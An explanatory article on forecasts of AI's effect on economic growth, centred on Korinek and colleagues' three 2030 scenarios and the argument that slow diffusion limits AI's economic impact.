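# AI and economic growth: slow adoption or rapid automation, and how to tell which is happening

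## Growth rates, productivity and the spread of a technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do a growing share of desk work, but economists and AI developers disagree widely about how much this will raise economic growth. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, projects that AI will raise US productivity by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years. In scenarios by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, growth reaches 18 percent a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* presents these figures side by side, although the first is a ten-year total and the second is a yearly rate. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes AI insiders and economists as still far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground.

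### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the finished goods and services an economy produces in a year. "Growth" usually means the yearly percentage change in GDP after taking out inflation. GDP can grow because people work more total hours or because labour productivity, the output per hour worked, rises.

Labour productivity has two main sources. Workers may have more capital, such as machines, buildings and computers, or they may produce more with the same capital because someone has found a better method or design. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Statisticians cannot observe it directly, so they estimate how much the extra labour and capital should have produced and attribute the rest to TFP.

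*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's institute, starts with a no-AI path, the course the economy would have followed without AI. On this path, the labour force grows by 0.33 percent a year and output per worker by 1.67 percent, so GDP grows by 2 percent. TFP growth accounts for 1 point of the 1.67. Capital per worker also grows by 1.67 percent a year, and because capital earns 40 percent of income, this growth contributes 40 percent of 1.67, which is the remaining 0.67 points.

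Two forecasts for the same economy can seem to conflict if one gives TFP and the other gives GDP. In the middle one of the paper's three scenarios for 2030, AI raises TFP by about 3 percent but GDP by 8.3 percent, mostly because firms install a lot of extra capital to do the work that AI takes over.

GDP also misses some of AI's possible benefits. AI use at home lies largely outside GDP, and Korinek and colleagues do not put a value on it. The managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* raises the possibility, on the blog Conversable Economist, that better health from AI-based research will matter more to people than the extra output.

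The usual yardstick for any boost is the US record. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out, and it did so through the arrival of electricity, antibiotics, the computer and the internet. (This 2 percent is per person. The 2 percent of the no-AI path is total GDP, so it's slightly slower growth for each worker.)

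### What AI can do, who uses it, and how far it spreads

Suppose a partner at a law firm gives an AI system fifty old leases, and it finds the risky clauses as reliably as a junior lawyer would. A capability is what a system can do when someone tries it on a task, so this system has the capability to find risky clauses even if nobody at the firm ever uses it again.

Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to start using AI. For example, a law firm adopts AI when a partner buys licences and some of the lawyers begin to run leases through it.

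Diffusion is the spread of AI through the whole economy, including the changes to organisations, rules and skills it requires. This is the slow part for the law firm. Someone has to answer for the clause that the system missed, and the insurer and the client may want a say in who that is. A firm that bills by the hour earns less from a review that takes ten minutes, so it may have to change how it charges. If junior lawyers used to learn the trade by reading leases, they need another way to learn it. Thousands of other firms then have to make similar changes, as do hospitals and town halls, where the tasks and rules are different.

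*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute and written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, bases its account of slow change on this distinction. It also puts two stages before adoption, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises as invention, such as a new way to train a model, and innovation, which means making a product for some real use. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam relies heavily on recall of legal knowledge and largely leaves out the practical skills of a working lawyer. Capability is specific to a task, so passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can review a lease.

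The number of people who have adopted AI is a poor measure of how much work is done with it. Korinek and colleagues instead use the diffusion share, which is the fraction of instances of a task that people actually do with AI. Contract review is a task, for example, and reviewing one contract is an instance of it. If every lawyer in a firm has an AI licence but only one contract in ten is reviewed with AI, adoption looks complete but the diffusion share is 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a real example of this gap. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, but most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Use has grown quickly since then.

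### A higher level or faster growth

Suppose a technology raises output 10 percent above what it would otherwise have been, and the gain takes ten years to arrive. During those years it adds about 1 percentage point to annual growth, so growth of 2 percent becomes 3 percent. Growth then returns to 2 percent, but output stays permanently 10 percent above its old path, which is called a level effect.

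A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. If annual growth rises from 2 to 3 percent and stays there, output is about 10 percent above its old path after ten years, 34 percent after thirty and 63 percent after fifty.

A decade of 3 percent growth would fit either case, so the two can be told apart only by what happens after the first ten years.

Forecasts often combine level effects and growth effects. One forecast in Cunningham's (2025) compendium assumes that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that cognitive work makes up about 60 percent of the economy by wages. Multiplying these gives a level effect of 18 percent, which is spread over ten years and so adds about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth during that time. The forecast then adds a growth effect of 1 point a year. The level effect contributes more at first, but after about seventeen years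 the cumulative contribution of the growth effect is larger.

The claim that AI will permanently raise the growth rate is much stronger than the claim that it will raise the level of GDP. The most obvious way it could raise the growth rate is by helping scientists and engineers find ideas faster. Korinek and colleagues find a weaker effect, because in their model proportional gains become harder to find as ideas accumulate. A one-time increase in research, even if sustained, eventually leaves the economy with a larger stock of ideas that grows no faster than before. The yearly effect is also small. If AI makes GDP 5 percent larger and research spending rises with it, TFP growth rises from 1.00 percent to at most 1.05 percent. They say their estimate is probably a lower bound, since the model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

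Even a one-time rise in the level of output can produce fast growth for a while if it arrives quickly. Suppose AI eventually makes output 20 percent higher. If the gain takes twenty years to spread, it adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, which is hard to distinguish from the effects of recessions and recoveries. If it takes five years, it adds about 3.7 points a year, which would be easy to see. Only the speed of diffusion differs between the two cases, which is why so much of the argument about AI and growth is about speed.

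### Doubling times

Growth compounds, so small differences in growth rates become large differences in output over time. An economy growing at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For low rates, this is close to 70 divided by the growth rate in percent.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 1.3 |
| 4 percent | 18 | 1.8 |
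| 15 percent | 5 | 8.1 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 51 |

Ten years of 15 percent growth would expand an economy as much as seventy years of 2 percent growth. The last row shows the usual threshold for "explosive growth". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces this threshold to work by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu, who use the term for growth at about ten times the historical rate.

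Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, suggest first estimating how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then converting that estimate into an annual growth rate. Becoming twice as rich takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent, and another fifteen years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they are now. Moll and Imas think most people would name much lower growth rates if asked this way. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and they call even that massive.

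### What "1 to 2 percent" means

The phrase "1 to 2 percent" turns up constantly in this debate, and it has at least three meanings.

It can mean that the economy grows by 1 to 2 percent a year, which for the United States is either no change or a slight slowdown.

An AI boost to growth can mean an extra 1 to 2 percentage points a year, on top of the growth that would have happened anyway. The US economy would then grow 3 or 4 percent a year instead of 2, and double in 23 or 18 years instead of 35. If the boost lasted twenty years, output would end up 21 to 47 percent above the no-AI path. This is large by recent standards. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) attributes about one point of US growth in the late 1990s, a period people remember as a boom, to the spread of broadband internet.

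It can also mean 1 to 2 percent in total. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That's Not So Bullish* quotes *The Economist* giving Acemoglu's estimate as a gain of 1 to 2 percent over a decade. That is 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points per year, about a tenth of the boost in the second meaning.

From here on, "1 to 2 points" means the boost to annual growth in the diffusion-limited scenario, in which AI capabilities keep improving but slow diffusion limits the boost to roughly that range.

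People disagree about whether a forecast like that is optimistic. *On Not Feeling the AGI*, a 2025 blog post, quotes the AI policy writer Dean Ball as expecting AI to add 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points to annual growth for about twenty years, which he calls "*wildly* optimistic and bullish". The post itself argues that one could only get a figure as low as about 2 percent a year by combining several pessimistic assumptions, including "widespread diffusion bottlenecks".

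Some people call the diffusion-limited scenario the "economic normal", a phrase with no known author or agreed definition. Two similar terms are better documented. Jones, in lecture slides from February 2026, calls the slow scenario "business as usual". Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" is closer to the "economic normal". By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they had to explain that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

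### Four positions

Most of the serious forecasts rest on one of four ideas, or on some mixture of them.

Acemoglu argues that AI will affect few tasks. If it can do only about 5 percent of the economy's tasks more cheaply than people can, even large savings on those tasks will add little to overall growth. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, puts the gain at about 0.1 percentage points a year.

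Others, including Narayanan and Kapoor and the economist Tyler Cowen, think that AI will be able to do a lot but that organisations will be slow to use it. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, observes that a big part of GDP already comes from inefficient sectors that are government-run or depend on subsidies, and he expects these sectors to adopt AI late or use it badly.

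The weak-links view, which Jones has set out most fully, is that total output depends on the essential tasks that improve slowly, however fast the others get. This would hold even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow. A law firm that reviews a contract in ten seconds, for example, may still wait three weeks for the other side to agree to it. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones 2026), the Chinese translation of Jones's essay, growth could still pass 5 percent a year once AI has automated nearly all of the weak links. The translation discloses that Jones became a paid employee of Anthropic on 30 June 2026, after the essay had reached proofs.

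The fourth position is that automation will be rapid and broad enough to overwhelm these limits. *AI and explosive growth redux*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes the group's model, in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated just 30 percent of economically useful tasks, and passes 30 percent once that share reaches between 50 and 70 percent. The model leaves out regulatory friction, one of the main things the slow-adoption camp expects to matter.

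## Three scenarios for 2030 in one model

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth mostly come from separate models, so it is hard to see why one is ten times larger than another. In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues built one model of the US economy and ran it with three sets of assumptions about AI. By 2030, the modeled economy grows 2.4 percent a year under "modest change", 5.4 percent under "substantial change" and 15.4 percent under "extreme change".

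Anthropic, which develops and sells AI systems, published the paper through its institute. Acemoglu and more than a dozen other economists commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions. Several of their objections appear in *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's interactive version of the model, where readers can enter their own assumptions.

### The formula

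Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a collection of tasks and describe AI's effect on them with three numbers. The affected task share, *m*, is the fraction of the economy's tasks that AI can affect. The diffusion share, *d*, is the fraction of their instances that people do with AI. The gain per task, *a*, measures how much cheaper AI makes each of those instances. The rise in TFP is then roughly:

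TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

This is an application of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of all spending in an economy, and it becomes 10 percent cheaper. By the theorem, the economy can now produce about 0.2 percent more (10 percent of 2 percent) with the same labour and capital. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the bookkeepers made the saving or who their customers are. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) used a version of the theorem to estimate AI's effect from the fraction of tasks it affects and the average saving on each.

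The formula needs *m*, *d* and *a* because the whole gain is zero if any one of them is zero. At the law firm with the fifty leases, for example, the leases don't count towards *m* if AI can't review them. If the lawyers use AI on one lease in ten, the firm saves nothing on the other nine. If checking the AI's work takes a lawyer nearly as long as reading the lease, *a* is close to zero.

The 0.6 is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Korinek and colleagues measure *m* as a wage-weighted share of the work people did before AI, so they multiply it by 0.6 to get a share of all spending. They use 60 percent, the conventional US figure. Brown (2026), in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, gives a record low of 53 percent for the second quarter of 2026, which would make every TFP gain below about an eighth smaller.

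The gain *a* is in natural logarithms. A value of 0.30 means that the same spending gets 1.35 times as much of the task done (*e* to the power 0.30), a productivity gain of 35 percent. A value of 0.45 is a gain of 57 percent, and 0.80 means that productivity on the task more than doubles.

### From mid-2026 to 2030

All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, with *m* at 0.14 and *d* at 0.10. AI is therefore involved in about 1.4 percent of the economy's work.

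The figure for *m* comes from records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, at work. It is the share of working time spent on tasks with significant Claude use, and a task counts half if Claude assists a person with it. The average is 0.22 in what the paper calls cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and 0.01 in all others. The figure for *d* starts from Census Bureau surveys of firms. Korinek and colleagues lower the survey figure because firms that use AI use it for only some of their work.

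Today's *a* ranges from 0.30 to 0.45 across the scenarios, based on field trials and on firms that adopted AI early. An estimate from conversations with Claude is much higher, at 1.6. The scenarios' values imply that AI has so far raised TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 percent.

The values for 2030 are assumptions:

| | Mid-2026 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected task share, *m* | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
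| Diffusion share, *d* | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task, *a* | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of all work done with AI, *m* × *d* | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |

Putting them into the formula gives:

- Modest: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.0072, or 0.7 percent
- Substantial: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.0324, or about 3 percent
- Extreme: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.144, or about 15 percent after converting from logs

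The gain in the extreme scenario is twenty times that in the modest one, although none of the three inputs is more than three times as large. People who disagree only moderately about what AI can do, how widely people will use it and how much it helps can therefore make very different forecasts.

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, because it holds each task's share of spending fixed. Korinek and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so when a task becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy uses only about 5 percent more of it. Spending on the task falls, so further savings on it add less to TFP. When they solve the model exactly, TFP in the extreme scenario is 13.4 percent higher instead of 15 percent. The correction is tiny in the other two scenarios.

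Economists have studied this problem for other kinds of shock. EconomicDynamics' *Research Agenda* compares US electricity production with Walmart, each with sales of about 3 percent of GDP. Hulten's theorem gives them equal weight, but a power failure would do far more harm than trouble at Walmart. It would also reduce output by more than an equally large improvement in electricity production would raise it. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended the theorem to large shocks, whose effects also depend on elasticities of substitution and on the links between industries.

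### The results

The full model gives these results for the start of 2030:

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
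| Wage in cognitive occupations | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Extra capital makes the GDP gain more than twice the TFP gain in every scenario. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger. Capital's share of income is 40 percent, so the extra capital adds a little over 5 percent to GDP, and TFP adds another 3 percent.

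The modest gain amounts to ten extra months of ordinary growth over about four years, which would be hard to see in the GDP figures. In the substantial scenario, the economy grows faster than the 4.7 percent it reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. The labour share also falls four points in four years, nearly as much as in the four decades after 1980. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed US adults, and the typical answers lead to results close to this scenario.

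The extreme scenario has no precedent. Its economy is booming, yet its unemployment rate is higher than the annual peak of just under 10 percent reached after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Why wages don't follow productivity

The TFP formula has no term for whether AI helps workers or replaces them. If AI makes a lease review a third cheaper, productivity rises by the same amount whether a lawyer does the review with AI or the AI does it alone. But when the AI works alone, the lawyer earns nothing from the review and all the pay goes to the owners of the computers and software, even if the client saves very little.

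The automation share is the fraction of AI's work that it does alone. Korinek and colleagues set it at 50 percent in the modest scenario, 75 percent in the substantial one and 90 percent in the extreme one. For comparison, about half of Claude's use in its chat service looks like automation, as does about three quarters of its use through companies' own software.

AI may also create new tasks for people, such as checking an AI's care plan for a patient. Korinek and colleagues assume that for every four tasks AI automates, two new ones appear in the modest scenario, one in the substantial scenario and none in the extreme scenario. In the US, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the forty years before 1987, but from 1987 to 2017 they appeared at about half the rate that automation removed old ones.

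The share of all tasks that moves from people to machines, after subtracting the new tasks, is 1 percent in the modest scenario, about 7 percent in the substantial one and 27 percent in the extreme one.

The effect on average wages depends on how easily firms can get more capital. If they could get as much as they wanted at the same price, workers would eventually receive the whole productivity gain, and the average wage in the substantial scenario would be 5.6 percent above the no-AI path. But if computers and data centres are scarce, their owners can charge more, and each 1 percent rise in the price of using capital lowers wages by about two thirds of a percent.

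Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in that price. If it grew by only 1 percent, the average wage would be 1.6 percent below the no-AI path in the substantial scenario and 9.2 percent below it in the extreme one, while TFP would barely change. They chose the higher number because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which firms can finance on world markets and build in a year or two. That seems reasonable, but whether AI raises or lowers the average wage in the model depends on this choice.

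Workers can do badly even with fairly ordinary growth. In one variant, Korinek and colleagues keep the substantial scenario's values for *m*, *d* and *a* but combine scarce capital with the extreme scenario's automation, lack of new tasks and difficulty in changing occupations. GDP is 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP without AI. Compensating cognitive workers in full would take 84 percent of the GDP gain.

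The effects also differ between occupations, which the averages don't show. AI reduces demand for cognitive work, so some cognitive workers have to look for other jobs, and a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. People who are already electricians benefit, because a richer economy needs more of their work and AI can't do it. In the extreme scenario, workers receive 45 percent of the income in an economy that is 32 percent larger. That equals about 60 percent of the original economy, so their total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Income from capital is 81 percent higher.

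How quickly wages adjust determines how much cognitive workers lose in pay and how much in jobs. In the extreme scenario, if wages adjusted immediately, cognitive pay would fall 42 percent below its level without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages took seven years to close half the gap, pay would be 2.8 percent above that level, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

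### Very capable AI that spreads slowly

The values of *m*, *d* and *a* all rise from one scenario to the next, so none of the three scenarios matches the diffusion-limited one. The sums in this part are a separate first-order calculation using the paper's formulas, not results from the paper.

Suppose *m* and *a* reach their extreme values of 0.5 and 0.80, but *d* only reaches 0.20, as in the modest scenario:

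0.6 × 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.048

TFP is then about 4.8 percent higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. On the extreme path, about 0.4 percentage points of that gain had already arrived by mid-2026. The rest comes over three and a half years and adds about 1.3 points a year to TFP growth. If *d* stays at 0.10, the total gain is 2.4 percent, or about 0.6 points a year. The extreme scenario itself adds about 4 points a year, calculated the same way.

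These boosts are to TFP, and GDP would rise by more. With the extreme scenario's automation and no new tasks, the paper's first-order equation for output per worker gives a GDP boost of about 3 points a year when *d* reaches 0.20 and 1.3 points when it stays at 0.10. With the modest scenario's automation share and new tasks, the 3 points become about 2. (All of these are slightly too high, since they ignore unemployment.)

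If AI becomes this capable by 2030, diffusion has to be very slow to keep the boost to GDP growth at 2 points or less. *d* could rise to only about 15 or 20 percent, so people would still not be using AI for at least four fifths of the work it could improve, even though it would more than double productivity on that work. This is possible, and Korinek and colleagues point out that earlier technologies often spread much more slowly than chatbots have. But a delay of a year or two in an otherwise rapid rollout would not keep the boost that small for long.

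The 2026 value of *m* is based on what people use Claude for, while the 2030 values are based on ratings of what AI could feasibly do. Some of the rise from 0.14 to 0.5 could therefore reflect wider use instead of better AI, so the formula separates capability from diffusion less cleanly than it appears to.

Weak AI that spreads quickly could also keep growth close to normal. With the modest values of *m* and *a* but the extreme value of *d*, TFP rises by 2.2 percent, or about half a point a year. Because the model uses only the product of *m* and *d*, slow growth alone would not show which of the two was limiting it.

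### What the model leaves out

The model covers only cognitive work, so it has no robots that could do the jobs of electricians or nurses. This is the main reason Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030. It also means the 34 percent rise in other workers' pay in the extreme scenario depends on AI not doing physical work.

The model has no demand slumps either. In a real economy, people who lose their jobs spend less, which can cost other people their jobs. This omission matters most in the extreme scenario, where nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The model also leaves out ordinary recessions, financial crises, the extra demand from building data centres and, as Brown notes, political opposition to data centres or to AI development in general.

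In the model, research doesn't improve AI, and even in the extreme scenario AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030. Any gains from AI systems improving their successors are already included in the assumed values of *a*. Anthropic writes that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves its successors, and the model can't predict whether such AI will be developed. More than one reviewer thought that Korinek and colleagues were underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

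Some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one was already too low given the data. Some also doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios, so being in the middle doesn't make the substantial one a best guess.

### When the scenarios diverge

The scenarios diverge mostly after 2027, because *m* and *d* follow S-shaped curves from the same starting point in each scenario, and the differences in *m* and *d* multiply. Extending the paper's curves to January 2028 and applying the first-order formula gives TFP gains of about 0.4 percent in the modest scenario, 0.9 percent in the substantial one and 2.7 percent in the extreme one. The gap between the modest and extreme scenarios at that point is about a sixth of its size two years later.

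Weak effects on jobs so far are therefore consistent with both a modest outcome and the early part of an extreme one. Korinek and colleagues write that "none of the three can be ruled out" today. They expect the next year or two to make the path clearer, although Brown reports that other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

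## The case that adoption sets the pace

The diffusion-limited scenario holds only if people leave most of what a very capable AI could do unused for years. Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for expecting this in an April 2025 essay and a guide to it published that September.

### Four stages and their speed limits

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a technology goes through four stages (invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion), and a different factor slows each one.

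Researchers tend to work on whatever is popular, which can slow invention. For decades they neglected neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI has improved so quickly since 2025 that this looks like the weakest of the four limits, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that their case would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

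Building a product takes more work than a good demonstration suggests. For example, the systems that choose what people see on social media use general machine-learning models, but they can also contain around a million lines of other code that programmers had to write.

People have to learn what a product is good for before they adopt it. OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, were far better than its older models at hard questions. But about a year after their release, 7 percent of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1 percent of its free users used them on a given day, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. OpenAI then made GPT-5 choose the right kind of model automatically, and use rose dramatically. A product change ended that delay, so some adoption problems can be solved without years of learning.

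Diffusion is harder to predict because it often needs agreement between people who don't answer to one another. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks.

A product goes through these stages many times. A hospital tries an AI tool, finds out what is wrong with it and waits for a better version. If each round takes two years and the tool needs six rounds before doctors trust it with serious decisions, the process takes twelve years. A more capable model shortens this only if it reduces the number of rounds or the length of each one. Electricity, computers and the internet took several decades to go through this process, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI.

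Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion. In February 2025 he guessed that AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth, and he kept that estimate in a May 2026 keynote. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) summarises his argument that "human bottlenecks" will limit annual growth to about 2.5 percent, compared with 2 percent without AI. His estimate is below the 1 to 2 points of the diffusion-limited scenario, but after thirty years it would still make the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise be.

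Cowen is optimistic about the models themselves, but he thinks that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025). For example, if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept approving drugs at the same rate, patients would get no more new drugs than before, although they might get better ones.

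Many AI researchers also expect a long gap between capability and use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. The previous survey had put full automation at 2164, so the 2116 date is clearly not a firm estimate.

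### Obstacles that better AI can reduce

Where mistakes have serious consequences, organisations want proof that AI is reliable before they depend on it. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the signals it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In the tests it was therefore picking up cases that doctors had already spotted, when a warning was no longer useful.

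Better AI will make fewer mistakes, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to get much better at catching errors like Epic's. But proving that a system is reliable takes longer. If it handles *n* independent cases without a serious error, we can be 95 percent confident only that its rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. A more capable model doesn't shorten this test unless a simulation can replace the real cases.

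People in organisations also know a lot that nobody has written down. An AI system may process every lease in a law firm's files without finding out which landlord always gives way in the last week of negotiations. The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* compares this knowledge to cooking skill, since someone who has never cooked will make a poor dinner even with a good kitchen and a very detailed recipe. Its writers, a journalist and an AI researcher, found that experts often had solid answers to questions that no book or website covered.

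AI developers can buy some of this knowledge. One engineer described paying up to $300 each for examples of Socratic dialogues, and Cowen expects gathering data for AI to become a big new category of job. More capable AI could also learn on the job, as new employees do. But even a very good model can't learn from records it can't access. Companies are wary of sending sensitive data to AI developers, and health privacy rules limit what a hospital can share.

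Even a reliable, well-informed system may save a firm little until the firm changes how it operates. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* argues that firms often have to redesign themselves from the ground up to benefit from a technology as broad as AI. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of most office work, so the steps AI speeds up next are rarely the bottlenecks.

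A law firm could also use the time it saves to do more of the same work. Preston Byrne, a lawyer quoted in The Gradient, recalled that lawyers in the 1970s could document a multi-million-dollar deal in 15 pages because retyping was such a nuisance. He expected AI to put the thousand most likely edge cases into the first draft, and the two sides to argue about them for weeks. Each firm would be more productive by its own measure, though the deal might take longer.

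AI developers have started to help customers reorganise their work. OpenAI sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on advice about how much pesticide to apply. This makes adoption easier for those customers, but it suggests the model alone was not enough.

### Driverless cars

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop: better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data for the next version. This process took over two decades because each round put real people at risk and the companies could expand only a little at a time. In 2025, Second Thoughts noted that cars from Waymo, Google's sister company, still couldn't offer rides on freeways or in snow.

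Industry insiders were far too optimistic about self-driving. The Gradient cites a review by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders of 31 predictions that insiders had made about it since 1960. All 27 of the predictions that had come due were wrong.

Self-driving car companies that tried to move faster than Waymo mostly did worse. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record and lost its licence, which was a big part of why it fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think Waymo owes much of its success to safety, so they expect competition to reward caution in this kind of business. This is a small sample, though, and Waymo may have had other advantages.

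By 2026 Waymo had strong evidence that its cars were safe. The company found that over more than 270 million driverless miles, they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Yet on 11 November California barred them from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had been hurt, and then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

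Both the company and the state could have been right on the facts. An average over millions of miles doesn't reliably predict what a car will do in a rare situation, and a driver who ignores a police roadblock is alarming even if he seldom crashes. Regulators also have to answer for the failures they allow, but few people will blame them for crashes that more driverless cars might have prevented. So a system can be much safer than human drivers on average and still lose permission to operate.

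The same record can also support the case for rapid automation. Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets after the ban, which would have seemed unlikely a few years earlier. Most desk work also carries much less risk than driving, so software that reviews leases should spread faster than driverless cars did.

### Obstacles outside the technology

In many professions, the person who uses AI is responsible for its mistakes. A majority of US doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. Those figures are old now, but a doctor who follows a chatbot's advice is still liable if it harms the patient. A better chatbot makes that risk easier to accept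 but doesn't remove the liability.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a rebuttal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-moving AI 2027 scenario, first disputes the claim that AI will diffuse slowly. It treats that claim mainly as a prediction that safety worries will keep people from using AI, perhaps for decades. But safety is only part of the argument for slow diffusion, because licensing rules can reserve work for people even after everyone agrees that a machine does it well.

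Institutions can remove such obstacles when they want to. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025) cites biometric identity in India as an example. The Unique Identification Authority of India set standards, verification rules and lines of accountability, so banks and government agencies could build the system into their work without each having to judge its reliability. A medical regulator or a large insurer could do something similar for AI, though how soon depends more on politics than on improvements in the models.

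People may also resist AI because it can do their jobs. *The Manager's AI Dilemma*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, covers research by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas on managers who hold back AI that threatens their own roles, which can happen even when the returns are good and senior leaders support it. London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median wage, although technology that could replace some or all of their work has existed for decades. Cowen told someone in AI that the way to convince him would be to have him sit in on a Faculty Senate meeting. More capable AI could increase resistance because it threatens more people's jobs.

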